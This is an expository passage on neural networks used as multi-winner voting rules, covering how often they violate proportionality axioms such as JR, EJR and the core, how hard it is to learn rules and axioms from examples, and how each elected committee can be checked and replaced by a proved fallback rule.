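| Approval voting | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 25.4% |
| PAV | 4.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.8% | 30.8% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 44.2% |
| Method of Equal Shares | 4.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6% | 35.1% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 4.9% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 84.5% |

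The network had the lowest average axiom violation rate of any rule tested. The lowest possible average was 0.9%, because some axioms conflict. A second network, trained on only six axioms that together imply the rest, did worse than the first, even on those six.

Rules designed for proportionality sometimes violated proportionality axioms more often than other rules did. The Borda count, which is not designed for proportionality, violated Dummett's condition half as often as PAV. One reason is that PAV and the Method of Equal Shares use only approvals, while Dummett's condition depends on rankings. The single transferable vote, which is proportional and uses rankings, never violated it. PAV and Equal Shares never violated JR, EJR or the core. Peters's theorem guarantees this for PAV, since it covers all committees with up to seven seats.

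The overall average depends heavily on the Condorcet axiom. Without it, the Borda count's average falls to about 1.2%, below the network's 1.7%. The axiom also favours majorities. In an example from the paper, ten voters fill five seats. Six voters have the same ranking, and the other four all rank candidates 0 and 1 on top. Dummett's condition gives the four voters both of these candidates, while the Condorcet axiom gives all five seats to the majority's favourites. The majority's committee violates three of the 13 axioms, and every other committee violates at least four. A network trained to minimize the number of violated axioms would therefore learn to exclude both of the minority's favourites.

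Hornischer and Terzopoulou first trained networks to imitate known rules. One network matched plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, on about 95% of profiles. Plurality voting always satisfies neutrality, which requires that renaming the candidates only renames the winners, but the network violated it on almost 20% of profiles. A profile counted as a violation if any of 50 random renamings gave an inconsistent result. Adding renamed copies of elections to the training data helped no more than adding the same number of new elections.

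They then trained networks on the penalties alone. All the networks satisfied PO on every profile tested, but an ordinary network trained with the anonymity penalty still violated anonymity on 22% of profiles. Another design turns each ballot into a vector and averages the vectors, so the order of the voters cannot affect the result. To make it neutral as well, the researchers averaged its results over all 120 ways of renaming five candidates. This design guarantees anonymity and neutrality on every profile, whatever the network learns.

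### What a low average leaves open

Each axiom test by Hornischer and Terzopoulou used 400 random profiles. If a network passes all 400, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.75% of profiles from the same distribution. The test cannot rule out all failures, and this bound may not hold for other distributions.

A low violation rate may also reflect easy elections. Even random committees satisfied JR 95% of the time in Caiata and colleagues' tests. Xia (2025), in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, proves that if voters approve each candidate by tossing a coin, then with enough voters every committee is almost certain to satisfy EJR+ and be in the core, so such elections cannot be used to tell a proportional rule from a random one. With ten seats, for example, only about one voter in 2,048 would approve a given losing candidate and none of the winners, whereas a JR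 violation requires at least a tenth of voters to do so.

No amount of training can make Caiata and colleagues' networks satisfy JR on every profile, because their input omits information needed to satisfy it. The input consists of three tables showing which candidate wins each pairwise majority vote, how many voters prefer each candidate to each of the others, and how many voters rank each candidate in each position.

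Suppose eight voters rank four candidates, approve their top two and fill two seats. Four voters have {a, b} on top, and four have {c, d}. Within each group, the voters cover all four ways of ordering the top pair and the bottom pair. Every candidate then appears in each position equally often, and every majority vote between two candidates is a tie. The tables would be identical if the groups' top pairs were {a, c} and {b, d}, or {a, d} and {b, c}, so the network must elect the same two candidates in all three elections. In one of these elections, the two winners are the top pair of one group. The other four voters approve neither winner, even though they make up a quota and approve the same two candidates, so the result violates JR. The violation remains if we add candidates whom everyone ranks last.

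Networks trained on artificial votes can also do poorly on real ones. Caiata and colleagues tested networks trained on the mixture on 22 real profiles with seven candidates from PrefLib, a library of preference data. The networks' average violation rate was 10.2%, compared with 3.4% for PAV. Even electing the favourites of one randomly chosen voter did better, at 9.1%. The networks violated JR 3.5% of the time and the core 4.6%, while PAV and Equal Shares still violated neither.

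### Learning a rule or an axiom from examples

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, imagine a website that recommends 20 of more than 100 theatre shows each week. For ten weeks, visitors approve shows and paid experts choose the list. A rule learned from these ten examples then replaces the experts.

The possible rules resemble PAV, but the score a ballot gives a committee may depend on the ballot's size as well as on how many of its candidates are on the committee. With 100 candidates and 20 seats, such a rule has about 1,700 adjustable values. The number of examples needed to match the experts' rule on all but a share ε of elections grows at least in proportion to the number of values divided by ε, but never much faster. Ten examples are far too few. Xia's results imply that rules that, like PAV, ignore ballot size have only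 about 20 values to learn.

Finding a rule that fits the examples can be computationally hard, even with only one example. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that it is hard to decide whether any rule of this kind, other than one that scores all committees equally, would elect a given committee in a given election.

A learned rule that fits its training examples almost perfectly can still lack PAV's guarantee. Suppose the examples come from PAV with ten seats, but hardly any voter approves more than eight winners. The examples then contain little information about the values of a ninth and tenth representative, which are 1/9 and 1/10 under PAV. A learned rule might use 0.115 for both and still agree with PAV on nearly every election like those in the examples.

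Now suppose the voters organize into parties. Ninety of 100 voters approve the same ten candidates, and the other ten approve only c. A tenth seat for the larger group adds 90 × 0.115 = 10.35 points, while electing c adds 10. The learned rule therefore gives the majority every seat and violates JR, a flaw it had from the start but that had no effect until the voters changed. PAV elects c, because the majority's tenth seat would add only 9 points.

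Xia asks whether a system could learn the axiom itself from examples of profiles and all their acceptable committees. Xia's linear theory describes a profile by the number of voters who cast each possible ballot. Rules such as PAV and axioms such as JR can be expressed as comparisons between weighted sums of these counts. PAV compares two committees' scores, while JR compares a quota with the number of voters who approve a losing candidate and nobody on the committee.

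JR, EJR, EJR+ and the core all belong to a class of axioms that set a threshold for each possible group of ballots. The number of examples needed to learn an unknown axiom from this class grows doubly exponentially with the number of candidates, and is already on the order of 100 million for five candidates. Far fewer examples are needed if the axiom's form is known and only its strictness must be learned. For approximate versions of the core with five candidates and two seats, the number is below 100. Experts could therefore use examples to show how strict a version of the core they want, but examples are a very inefficient way to discover an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

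### Checking each committee

Proving that a trained network satisfies an axiom on every input is difficult. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this problem for auctions designed by neural networks, where researchers can so far certify only in restricted settings that bidders gain nothing by lying. Checking whether one committee satisfies an axiom for one profile is often much easier.

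Suppose a network fills three seats for 12 voters by electing a, b and c. A quota is four voters.

| Voters | Approved candidates | Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c | 3 |
| 2 | a, d | 1 |
| 3 | d, e | 0 |
| 1 | e | 0 |

To check JR, we count each losing candidate's supporters who have no representative. Candidate d has five supporters, but a represents two of them, which leaves three. Candidate e has only four supporters, but none has a representative. These four make up a quota, so the committee fails JR. The committee of a, b and d passes because it leaves only one voter unrepresented.

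The check for EJR+ repeats this count for every ℓ from 1 to the number of seats. The committee fails if some losing candidate has at least ℓ quotas of supporters who each have fewer than ℓ representatives. EJR is weaker but harder to check, because the members of an objecting group must all approve the same ℓ candidates, and there may be a huge number of sets of ℓ candidates to consider. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large elections. A single objecting group is still enough to prove that a committee fails.

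*Faster Verification of PJR+ via Mincuts* (2026) reports the same contrast between PJR and PJR+, and Becker and colleagues report it between the core and core+:

| Guarantee | Difficulty of checking a committee | Method for a fast check |
|---|---|---|
| JR | polynomial | one count per losing candidate |
| PJR | coNP-complete | – |
| PJR+ | polynomial | minimum cuts in a network |
| EJR | coNP-complete | – |
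| EJR+ | polynomial | one count per losing candidate and ℓ |
| Core | coNP-complete | – |
| Core+ | polynomial | linear program that looks for valid payments |

Anyone who wants EJR or the core can therefore check EJR+ or core+ instead. A committee that passes also satisfies the weaker guarantee, but one that fails might still satisfy it.

Fast checks also exist when voters rate candidates instead of approving them. Skowron's method for checking versions of EJR+ goes through the losing candidates one at a time and repeatedly removes voters who cannot belong to an objecting group. With 1,000 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats, it takes at most on the order of 550 million steps, which an ordinary computer can handle.

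All these checks cover only the ballots they receive, which may be wrong if a model predicted them.

### Replacing committees that fail

A system could have a network propose a committee, check it for core+, and, if it fails, replace it with one found by Becker and colleagues' polynomial-time search. Every committee the system returns would then have either passed the check or come from a search proved to satisfy core+, so the system would satisfy core+ on every profile. This would hold even if the network were badly trained or the voters were unlike any in its training data, though the system would then use the search more often. Operators could treat a sudden rise in replacements as a sign that something had changed.

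No one seems to have published a test of such a system. Caiata and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often it would have to use the proved rule. Their networks violated the core about once in 1,000 artificial elections, but about once in 22 real elections with seven candidates. A system that enforced core+ would have to use the proved rule at least as often, because core+ is a stronger requirement than the core.

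The method works only for axioms that we can check from one profile and one outcome. Anonymity compares outcomes across profiles, so if the network violates it, the whole system can too, even if every committee passes the check. The method also has no fast fallback rule that is proved to satisfy both PO and JR, because no polynomial-time rule can guarantee both unless P = NP.

The network is still useful because many committees can satisfy the same guarantee, and it can help choose among them. The theatre website could learn which shows its experts favour and require only that the final list satisfy EJR+. Brill and Peters point out that the simple structure of EJR+ makes it possible to optimize over all committees that satisfy it, so if a list failed, the website could look for the one that passes and that the learned rule scores highest. For core+, the website could start Becker and colleagues'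 search from the rejected committee and stop at the first one that passes, which may keep many of the network's choices.
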